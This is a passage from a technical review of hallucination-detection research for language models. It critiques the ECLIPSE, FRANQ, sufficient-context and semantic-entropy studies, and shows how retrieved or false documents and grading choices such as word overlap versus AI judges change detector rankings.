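Suppose a model gives a revenue figure a probability of 0.02 without the passage and 0.60 with it. The gain is ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.40. If the passage contains a different figure and the probability drops to 0.004, the gain is −1.61. A gain near 0 means that the passage made little difference, either because the model didn't use it or because the model already gave the answer a high probability. ECLIPSE then computes C by multiplying the gain by 1 if no fact in the answer contradicts the passage, by 0.5 if some do, and by 0 if all do.

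Singha's working detector is a logistic regression, p = σ(w·x + β), that learns a weight for each of seven features: semantic entropy, C, the answer's log probability with the passage and without it, the likelihood gain, the ratio of the two log probabilities, and the highest token probability. The detector doesn't use the risk formula, and nothing in the experiment estimates H_pref. The paper also proves when a system that adjusted its own entropy would have a single best setting, but Singha did not build such a system, so the results do not depend on the proof.

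The test used 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls, each with a passage and a correct answer. Singha made a false version of each answer by changing a number by 10% to 50%, swapping a name, reversing a claim such as "revenue increased", or adding a fact that was not in the passage. This produced 200 answers, half of them wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the log probabilities and ten sampled answers per question for calculating the entropy.

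| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy alone | 0.50 |
| Adding C | 0.68 |
| Adding the two log probabilities | 0.81 |
| Adding likelihood gain, ratio and highest token probability | 0.89 |

The "92%" in the paper's title is the drop in error rate from using ECLIPSE instead of entropy alone for selective prediction at 30% coverage, which keeps the 60 answers with the lowest risk scores. Of the 60 answers each method kept, 2 (3.3%) were wrong with ECLIPSE and 26 (43.3%) were wrong with entropy alone.

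### Problems with the planted-error test

Entropy could not have separated right answers from wrong ones in this test. ECLIPSE samples its ten answers from the question and the passage, and a right answer shares both with its false copy, so the two have the same entropy, apart from sampling noise if it is measured twice. Suppose one question has an entropy of 0.3 and another has 0.9. The wrong answer to the second question scores higher than the right answer to the first, which counts as 1 towards the AUROC. The wrong answer to the first scores lower than the right answer to the second, which counts as 0. The other two comparisons are ties and count as ½ each, so the AUROC is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5. The comparisons cancel in the same way for any number of questions.

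The 92% figure is therefore relative to something close to random choice, which would leave 50% of the answers wrong. It isn't a fall in the number of false statements a model made, because GPT-3.5-turbo didn't make any of the false statements in the test.

Singha's plots show higher entropy for the wrong answers than for the right ones. This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.50, or with the right and wrong answers sharing the same questions and passages, so the plots are poor evidence that hallucinated answers have high entropy.

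The ablation also leaves out the most useful comparison, which is with a detector that uses only the evidence features. Every version tested includes entropy, so the experiment can't show whether entropy and evidence together work better than evidence alone. Entropy might still help in combination, for instance by identifying questions on which even right answers have low probability.

The planted errors were easy to detect with the evidence features. If a passage gives revenue as $81.8 billion, a model that has read it will give "$94.2 billion" a very low probability. A model's own errors are harder to catch this way because the model usually gave them a fairly high probability. The contradiction penalty also targets the kind of error that Singha planted in 85% of the false copies, which Singha acknowledges may have inflated the results. The penalty has an arithmetic flaw as well. Multiplying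 a gain of −1.61 by 0 raises it to 0, so an answer that the passage flatly contradicts ends up with more measured evidence than before.

The risk formula does not match its explanation. Singha writes that both overconfidence (entropy far below H_pref) and underconfidence can be problems, but in the formula, risk rises steadily with entropy. If a, b and C are 1, c is 0 and H_pref is 0.5, the risk is 0.18 at an entropy of 0, 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 1.5. To treat both extremes as dangerous, the formula would need to use the size of the gap between H and H_pref, for example by squaring it. As written, it gives a confident error the lowest risk possible for a given level of evidence, so only weak evidence can raise the score.

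Singha notes that six of the seven fitted weights had the expected sign. This is weak support for the theory, because likelihood gain is exactly the difference between two other features, and a regression can move weight among these three features without changing its predictions. The exception was the highest token probability, where higher values went with higher risk. Singha attributes this to models being confidently wrong, but the model in this experiment had not produced the wrong answers.

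Another experiment used Claude 3 Haiku, which did not supply log probabilities. Singha replaced them with rough estimates based on properties of the answer, and the AUROC fell to 0.59. ECLIPSE probably needs real log probabilities, since most of its features are built from them. But besides replacing the log probabilities, this experiment changed the model and the number of answers (800 instead of 200). Using the same rough estimates with GPT-3.5-turbo would have been a cleaner test.

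### Errors that models made themselves

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, worked with answers that models wrote and tried to predict factuality instead of faithfulness. They argue that a true statement is not a hallucination just because the retrieved documents leave it out. Their method, FRANQ, divides the probability that a claim is true into two branches:

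P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

This equation is a basic rule of probability, so FRANQ's accuracy depends on how well it estimates the terms.

1. Split a long answer into separate factual claims. A short answer counts as one claim.
2. Estimate P(faithful) with AlignScore, a small language model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim.
3. For the faithful branch, use the claim's probability given the question and the documents. For short answers, use semantic entropy instead.
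4. For the unfaithful branch, remove the documents and compute the probability of the same words from the question alone. This estimates how well the model's own knowledge supports the claim. For short answers, use a measure called the sum of eigenvalues, which roughly counts the different meanings among the sampled answers. It is 1 if they all match and 10 if ten answers have nothing in common.
5. Convert the branch scores to probabilities and combine them with the equation.

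The conversion is needed because a semantic entropy of 0.9 and a claim probability of 0.9 mean different things. Fadeeva and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing function that best fits a set of labelled claims. Suppose four claims have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the second and fourth are true. The second claim is true but scores lower than the third, which is false, so the method averages their labels of 1 and 0 and maps the four scores to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The main version of FRANQ calibrates each branch separately, using faithful claims for the faithful branch and unfaithful claims for the other.

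Suppose a claim has a faithfulness of 0.2, and the branch scores are 0.9 if it is faithful and 0.3 if it is not. FRANQ gives it a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If support from the model's own knowledge raised the second branch score to 0.95, the probability would be 0.94, even though the documents hardly mention the claim. ECLIPSE would rate such a claim as riskier, because documents add little to the likelihood of a claim the model already considers likely, and ECLIPSE counts a small likelihood gain as weak evidence.

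For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues used 1,000 test questions from each of four standard sets, with five Wikipedia passages per question. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets for two of the models. XGBoost is a general-purpose classifier, which they trained on all the available uncertainty scores.

| Score | Llama 3B Instruct | Falcon 3B Base |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore alone | 0.63 | 0.68 |
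| Semantic entropy alone | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Sum of eigenvalues alone | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| FRANQ | 0.80 | 0.73 |

When the models made their own errors, the pattern was the opposite of that in the planted-error test. The spread of sampled answers accounted for most of the ability to detect errors, and adding document support raised the AUROC by only about 0.01. FRANQ also had the highest area under the precision–recall curve on all four models tested, which included Llama 8B and Gemma 12B. This measure is higher when a score ranks false claims above true ones, and guessing gives roughly the share of claims that are false. FRANQ beat the best competing score by between 0.002 and 0.022. Fadeeva and colleagues chose the branch estimators for their performance, partly on questions from the same sets, so some of this small lead may come from that choice.

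In the long-answer tests, models answered 76 questions and were told to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. Among Llama 3B's unfaithful claims, the probability without documents found false ones with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the next best score. This supports having a separate branch for claims from memory. Overall results were mixed. The main version of FRANQ had the highest precision–recall area on Llama 3B and Falcon 3B, but it scored 0.081 on Llama 8B, compared with 0.102 for the highest token entropy in the claim, and 0.090 on Gemma 4B, compared with 0.112 for the probability without documents. The test sets for those last two models contained fewer than about 30 false claims each, so relabeling a few claims could change the ranking.

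The labels were uncertain. GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim, and student volunteers then rechecked every claim it had marked false or unverifiable. On Llama 3B's claims, the rechecking raised the estimated accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. Two people who checked the same 100 claims agreed on 87.

Nobody rechecked most of the claims that GPT-4o had marked true, and in a sample, about 10% of its "true" labels were wrong. For Llama 3B, about 1,420 of 1,782 claims went unchecked, of which perhaps 140 were false or unverifiable. Only about 100 claims were labelled false in the final data. A detector that correctly flagged some of the missed errors would get a lower score for doing so.

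### How documents change entropy

Documents change a model's output entropy, which makes it harder to combine entropy with document support. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) measured this effect by sampling ten answers to each question from Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, with and without documents. The table shows two of the paper's measures for factual questions from PopQA. Predictive entropy estimates the entropy over whole answers by averaging their negative log probabilities. Disagreement is the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

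| Documents supplied | Llama2 predictive entropy | Llama2 disagreement | Mistral predictive entropy | Mistral disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Found by keyword search | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Relevant | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Irrelevant documents made Mistral's answers almost as consistent as relevant ones did. If an engineer set an entropy threshold using questions without documents, the system would accept many more answers once it started retrieving documents, even if those documents were irrelevant.

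When irrelevant documents left Llama2's answer unchanged, its predictive entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909. Average entropy over all questions still fell, so the drop must have come from questions on which the answer changed. The irrelevant text apparently led the model to different answers, which it then gave more consistently.

Soudani and colleagues also proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should respond to documents. Uncertainty should fall if the documents support the model's existing answer or correct a wrong one. It should rise if the model keeps an answer that the documents contradict, or abandons a supported answer for a contradicted one. It should stay the same if the documents are irrelevant and the answer doesn't change. The table shows how disagreement among Llama2's answers on PopQA changed. For the first four rows, the researchers used keyword search and sorted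 the cases by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

| Answer without and with documents | Expected change | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | Fall | 0.220 to 0.048 |
| Same wrong answer both times | Rise | 0.286 to 0.101 |
| Wrong, then right | Fall | 0.547 to 0.044 |
| Right, then wrong | Rise | 0.320 to 0.128 |
| Same answer, irrelevant documents | None | 0.256 to 0.309 (not statistically significant) |

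Disagreement fell even when the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It was still two to three times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it gave some information about errors, but it couldn't be compared with values measured without documents.

To correct for this, Soudani and colleagues multiplied each uncertainty score by a factor that depends on document support:

adjusted uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05E − 0.05R₁ − 0.90R₂) × original uncertainty

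E measures whether the answers with and without documents agree. R₁ measures how well the documents support the answer given without them, and R₂ measures how well they support the answer given with them. All three range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the constants using 300 validation questions from each set. The factor is 0.20 if all three measures are 1 and 1.20 if all three are 0, so an uncertainty of 0.90 would become 0.18 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. Almost all of the adjustment depends on R₂.

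This worked better than FRANQ's small gain might suggest. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama2 with documents from a standard retriever.

| Method of checking support | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original entropy) | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
| Change in token probabilities | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.626 |
| General entailment model | 0.698 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
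| MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.725 |

The AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.09 with MiniCheck but fell slightly when the system estimated support from changes in the model's token probabilities. The benefit of combining the two signals therefore depends heavily on how well the system checks support. Differences between models and retrievers may also explain part of the gap between these results and FRANQ's.

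### Documents that do not settle the question

Likelihood gain and entailment both require an answer to check. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that needs only the question and the documents. They call the documents sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

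Models declined fewer questions when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence. They did not measure entropy, but their suggestion would fit the falls in entropy that Soudani and colleagues found with irrelevant documents.

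On the 115 human-labelled examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to 3.2% of questions with sufficient documents and 36.5% of those without. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate rose from 14.3% to 40.4%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 12.7% to 15.4%. These rates are rough because they come from groups of 63 and 52 examples, but they show that the risk from weak evidence differs between models.

A system that declined whenever the documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers. On standard question sets, the leading models in this study answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Many of these answers probably came from memory, while others needed only one missing fact or were lucky guesses on yes/no questions.

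Joren and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, which is a different measure of uncertainty from entropy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require several facts, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by more than 10 points when it answered only its safest questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose by more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, a harder set, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of 0 for Gemma, so the label had no effect.

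Retrieval scores, which show how closely a passage matches the question, take less computation but are a less reliable sign of support. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, removed low-scoring passages before Llama-3-8B answered. The share of answers that a judge model rated consistent rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on one set of expert questions, but fell from 65.3% to 49.7% on a financial set where the search often missed the right passage. Removing low-scoring passages helps only if the search gives the right passages high scores.

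### False and conflicting documents

A false document can both lower entropy and raise apparent support. It can also count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which only requires that the documents offer a plausible answer. Soudani and colleagues' rules do not cover this case because they assume that the documents are true and consistent. If a false document supports a model's wrong answer, a score that followed the first rule would show more confidence in the error.

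In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether exercise can lower cholesterol and allowed only the answers yes and no. Without documents, the model gave the correct answer, "yes", a probability of almost 1 and "no" a probability of about 6 in 100 million. After reading a web page that said exercise does not directly lower cholesterol, it gave "no" a probability of almost 1.

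The likelihood gain for the wrong answer was therefore about 16.6 nats, although the two prompts also differed in whether they told the model to use memory or the document. Entropy was practically 0. By both measurements, the false answer would have looked extremely safe, and it would also have passed a faithfulness check. When the document was correct, the model answered yes with a probability of 0.997, for an entropy of about 0.02 nats.

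Han and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes/no health questions. They turned off the reasoning mode in the two models that used it by default. They used the probability of the chosen answer as the confidence score. Entropy would give the same AUROC, because with only two possible answers, entropy always falls as the more likely answer gains probability.

| Documents supplied | Average accuracy | Average AUROC |
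|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 |
| False only | 42.5% | 0.477 |
| Correct, then false | 82.5% | 0.754 |
| False, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 |

When the models were given only a false document, entropy was no better than guessing at predicting their errors. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower on the quarter of questions where the models were most confident than on all the questions.

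Conflicting documents did not reliably raise entropy either. Adding a false document to a correct one lowered the average probability of the chosen answer by 0.048 or 0.060, depending on the order. Adding a correct document to a false one changed it by only 0.006 in either direction. Reversing the order of the two documents changed the answer for 18.6% of questions on average. In the cholesterol example, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct document came first and no when it came second, with a probability of almost 1 both times. Swapping the documents would have revealed this instability, but repeated sampling in a fixed order would not.

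*LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied passages from an ordinary search instead of pairing each question with a false document. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 5,008 questions ten times, each time from a different passage. Its average entropy was 1.22 nats on passages that two judge models considered misleading and 1.33 on all the others. This gap doesn't show that misleading passages produce lower entropy than supporting ones, because the other passages included many that neither helped nor misled.

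The researchers then kept the answer with the lowest entropy for each question. These answers had an average word overlap of 0.515 with the reference answers, compared with 0.477 for answers from the top search result and 0.327 for a random choice. But 30.3% of the selected passages were misleading, slightly more than the 28.9% among all the candidates. Choosing low entropy seems to have helped the system find passages that offered a definite answer, but not avoid misleading ones.

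Hsu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a short fixed instruction between the passage and the question. They used reinforcement learning to find wording that raised entropy on misleading passages and kept it low on supporting ones. The share of misleading passages selected fell to 26.0%, and the average overlap rose to 0.534. An instruction trained for one model sometimes worsened another model's results.

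Han and colleagues tried a different remedy. They trained classifiers to predict confident errors from the model's uncertainty and the content of the question and documents, then averaged the classifier's output with the model's confidence. When the models were given only a false document, this raised accuracy by 33.4 points over confidence alone at a target coverage of 25%. However, each arrangement of documents had its own classifier. A system would have to detect that its documents were false before it could use the classifier for false documents, and it could then discard the documents instead.

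A model's own knowledge offers another check. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible factual errors, then tested Llama 3B on the short questions. AlignScore became slightly worse than random at deciding which answers to reject. The probability that the model assigned to the answer without the documents was among the best single scores, and FRANQ did slightly better. But for this test, the researchers had replaced semantic entropy in FRANQ's faithful branch with that probability. The ordinary version of FRANQ doesn't detect when to make this switch, and the check can only work when the model has learned enough about the subject to assign a low probability to a false answer taken from the document.

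## Benchmark tests of entropy as a predictor of error

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a fuller study in *Nature* a year later. They limited their claim to arbitrary errors (confabulations), but most benchmarks count every wrong answer. A low AUROC may therefore mean only that many of the errors were consistent, which semantic entropy was not designed to detect.

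*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (exam questions with the answer options removed). The table gives the average AUROC across the four models.

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
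|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability per token | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

Both probes use the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before it answers. The semantic entropy probe is trained to predict whether semantic entropy will be above or below its median, and the correctness probe is trained to predict whether the answer will be right. Without any sampling, the semantic entropy probe kept more than half of semantic entropy's advantage over log probability on TriviaQA and BioASQ. It kept none of that advantage on MedicalQA, where the models got about a fifth of the questions right.

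Better statistics can also reduce the number of samples needed. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, matched the AUROC of the original method with 59% as many samples. They start with a Dirichlet distribution over the possible meanings and update it with the observed counts. Suppose there are three possible meanings, each with a starting count of 1, and ten samples all have the same meaning. The usual entropy estimate is 0, but theirs is 0.47 nats, because other meanings are still possible after ten samples. The method also treats the probability of each sampled answer as a minimum for its meaning, which makes even one sample useful. If that sample has a probability of 0.9, at most 0.1 is left for all other meanings.

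### Four small models and a strict error target

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.752 to 0.884, and the correctness probe did better than semantic entropy for one model and worse for two. The last column shows the results of a logistic regression that Phillips and colleagues trained on both scores.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Correlation | Both |
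|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.796 |

The correlations are modest, so the two scores contain partly different information. For Qwen3 4B, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of almost 0, and the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores.

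Phillips and colleagues describe the gains from combining entropy with the correctness probe as consistent, which is fair for entropy scores that take little compute. Adding the probe improved on log probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and on the semantic entropy probe in 9. But it improved on semantic entropy itself in only 5, and the average AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. One reason may be that the researchers trained the regression on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on questions it has seen, so the regression probably gave it too much weight. Each test set also had only about 150 questions, and most of the differences are within the margin of error.

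Even a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a system can reach a strict error target. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. Semantic entropy is 0 for 400 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. For the other 500 answers it is above 0, but its size is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The AUROC is 0.80, but if the system answers only when entropy is 0, 100 of its 500 answers are wrong. Entropy can't go below 0, so a stricter threshold can't reduce the error rate below 20% unless the system answers nothing.

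Similarly, for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, but no threshold brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined almost every question. Adding the correctness probe lowered this minimum error rate, even though the AUROC fell slightly to 0.791.

Phillips and colleagues set target error rates between 5% and 30%, tuned a threshold for each on one set of questions, and measured the error rate on another. Their target calibration error is the average gap between the target and measured rates. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but worsened the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.077. For Gemma 3 4B, it improved both, and the calibration error fell from 0.215 to 0.057. A team that needs a particular error rate therefore has to test for it directly.

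### Scoring the tokens of a single answer

A method that worked as well as semantic entropy but needed only one answer would avoid most of the computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which uses both the average and the highest token entropy in an answer. The average can be low even when one token is very uncertain, such as the year in an otherwise predictable sentence.

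1. Collect the token entropies from a set of answers that a judge considers right, and let F(z) be the share of those tokens with entropy at or below z.
2. Find the mean and the maximum token entropy of the new answer.
3. Compute CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum)).

Two four-token answers can have the same mean entropy of 0.5 but different distributions. Suppose every token in the first has an entropy of 0.5, while the second has three tokens at 0.1 and one at 1.7. If 85% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.5 or less and 98% have an entropy of 1.7 or less, the first answer scores 0.85 and the second 0.91, whereas the mean alone would rate them equally risky.

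Villani and colleagues tested CES on eight question sets and ten models. Six of the models were open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1. Among 17 methods, a version of CES that needs no labels had an average rank of 6.29, and the best method had 6.16. Average ranks had to differ by about 2.8 to be statistically significant, so this version of CES was statistically indistinguishable from the leading methods that sample many answers.

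This doesn't show that CES adds much to older single-answer scores such as perplexity, which is calculated from the average log probability per token. In the detailed results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, CES was within about 0.02 of perplexity in all 16 comparisons and scored lower in 6. On GPT-4o-mini, perplexity beat semantic entropy on all eight question sets. CES therefore came close to the methods that need more computation largely because they did no better than perplexity on many of these tests. The researchers also compared 44 variants of the formula on the same experiments and theirs ranked best, so its small lead over perplexity may shrink on new data.

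The evidence for using more than the mean comes from a separate analysis. Villani and colleagues pooled token entropies separately for right and wrong answers, removed the difference in means, and still found a significant difference in shape in all 80 experiments. Before that adjustment, the median gap between the two cumulative distributions was only 0.10, so the difference is real but small. The test also treats every token as an independent observation, but tokens in the same answer depend on one another, so the results look more certain than they are.

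### Results across kinds of task

These benchmarks consist mostly of trivia and reading questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on a wider range of tasks, using 17 datasets that include summaries, program code and calls to software tools. Every detector scored the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled as right or wrong, and the sampling methods all used the same five samples. The table shows AUROC averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

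| Kind of task | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science theorems | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool calls | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
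| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Length-normalised entropy averages the negative log probability per token over the five samples without grouping them by meaning. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states from labelled answers, had the highest average of these four in every row except the last. But reading hidden states doesn't guarantee good results, since the eight detectors that use a model's internals ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 overall with Llama-3.2-3B.

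Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task type, and it was close to chance on mathematics with both Llama models. Answer length may be part of the reason. An entailment model can easily group "Paris" with "It's Paris", but it may separate two worked solutions that reach the same number by different steps. Entropy would then be high whether the number was right or wrong.

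Length can't explain the weak results on short questions. There are also reasons to treat this benchmark with caution. The main table has more than 500 AUROC values, many of them between 0.50 and 0.55, but none is below 0.5. Detectors with little or no signal should score both above and below 0.5. The researchers most likely reversed any score that pointed the wrong way, which would turn an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60 and make weak detectors look useful. Some results for the Qwen models are also identical to two decimal places across different detectors, which suggests copying errors.

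Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama-3.1-8B model in *The Illusion of Progress* and reached a different ranking. They drew ten samples for each TriviaQA question and measured an AUROC of 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.789 for perplexity. They also found that the ranking of detectors depends on the method used to judge which answers are wrong.

### How grading changes the ranking

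Many benchmarks grade answers by word overlap. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. It divides that sequence's length separately by the answer's length and the reference's length, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results. A benchmark might count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50 and passes, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails, though it is equally correct. If the reference is "12 May 1998", the wrong answer "12 May 1989" matches two of the three words, so it scores 0.67 and passes.

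Janiak and colleagues graded the same answers both by word overlap and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. EigenScore and effective rank are based on the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Graded by word overlap | Graded by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
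| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but they divided by the lower figure. As a share of the starting value, the fall is 31%. Word overlap doesn't always inflate a detector's score. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 with word overlap to 0.832 with the AI judge.

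Human graders agreed much more closely with the AI judge than with word overlap. On 200 answers, agreement was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for word overlap, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary sample.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why bad grading can favour some detectors over others. Random grading errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 and give none an advantage. But if the errors depend on something that also affects the detector's score, such as length, they bias the result.

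Suppose a detector that flags long answers is tested on 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and half of each group is long. Length is unrelated to correctness, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks every long right answer as wrong, 25 answers are labelled right, all of them short, and 75 are labelled wrong, of which 50 are long. The measured AUROC is then 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.83, even though the detector cannot recognise errors.

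Repetition has a similar effect. Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthened the answers without changing their content. With word-overlap grading, one AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

Researchers disagree about whether answer length remains a useful predictor of error with better grading. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores across four models, four datasets and seven ways of grading. Length was competitive when they graded by word overlap but came last when they used AI judges. Janiak and colleagues also used an AI judge, but found that the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral and 0.721 for Llama, not far below semantic entropy's 0.732 and 0.773. Their prompts included five example answers, and wrong answers tended to be longer. Villani and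 colleagues also used an AI judge and found that length was among the weakest detectors. Whether wrong answers are longer probably depends on the model and the prompt, so a benchmark should report length as a baseline.

AI judges have their own biases. Valjakka and colleagues showed how much a judge's labels can depend on whether the prompt asks about faithfulness or factual correctness. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model acts as the judge and as part of the detector, its mistakes can make the detector look better than it is. They found that AI judges matched human graders best on 450 answers, but still recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave it out, so a detector that gives refusals high risk scores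 would benefit only under the first rule.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and two other detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, on Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in the languages with less training data, but the drop in the detectors' performance was often several times smaller. Detectors based on the models' internals did better than those based on sampling, as long as they had been trained on data that included the language being tested.

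That study used a rough rule to grade factual questions, counting any answer that contained the reference answer as right, so "Nigeria" would pass when the right answer was "Niger". In manual checks, the rule was correct for more than 95% of English answers and more than 88% of answers in other languages.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can measure the entropy of the steps, the answer or both. *Know What You Know* (2026) compared the two in tests on two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, using 1,000 problems and eight attempts at each. Answer entropy predicted errors slightly better than reasoning entropy, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.745 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.738 against 0.700 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

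AUROC can be misleading when it pools many attempts at many problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets the first question right nine times and the second once. A certainty score is 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. The score identifies the hard question but doesn't help in choosing among the answers to it.

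Zhou and colleagues measured how well a model's certainty separates hard questions from easy ones, and how well it separates right from wrong answers to the same question. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two Gemma 4 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model and all four certainty measures they tried, certainty was better at separating hard questions from easy ones. Token entropy averaged over the whole response was close to chance or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for every model except the smaller Gemma 4.

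Average token entropy depends heavily on the kind of text the model is writing. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had lower entropy than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word had lower entropy than the first. A response with many equations can therefore look more certain than one written in prose. Leaving out the later pieces of words did not consistently help.

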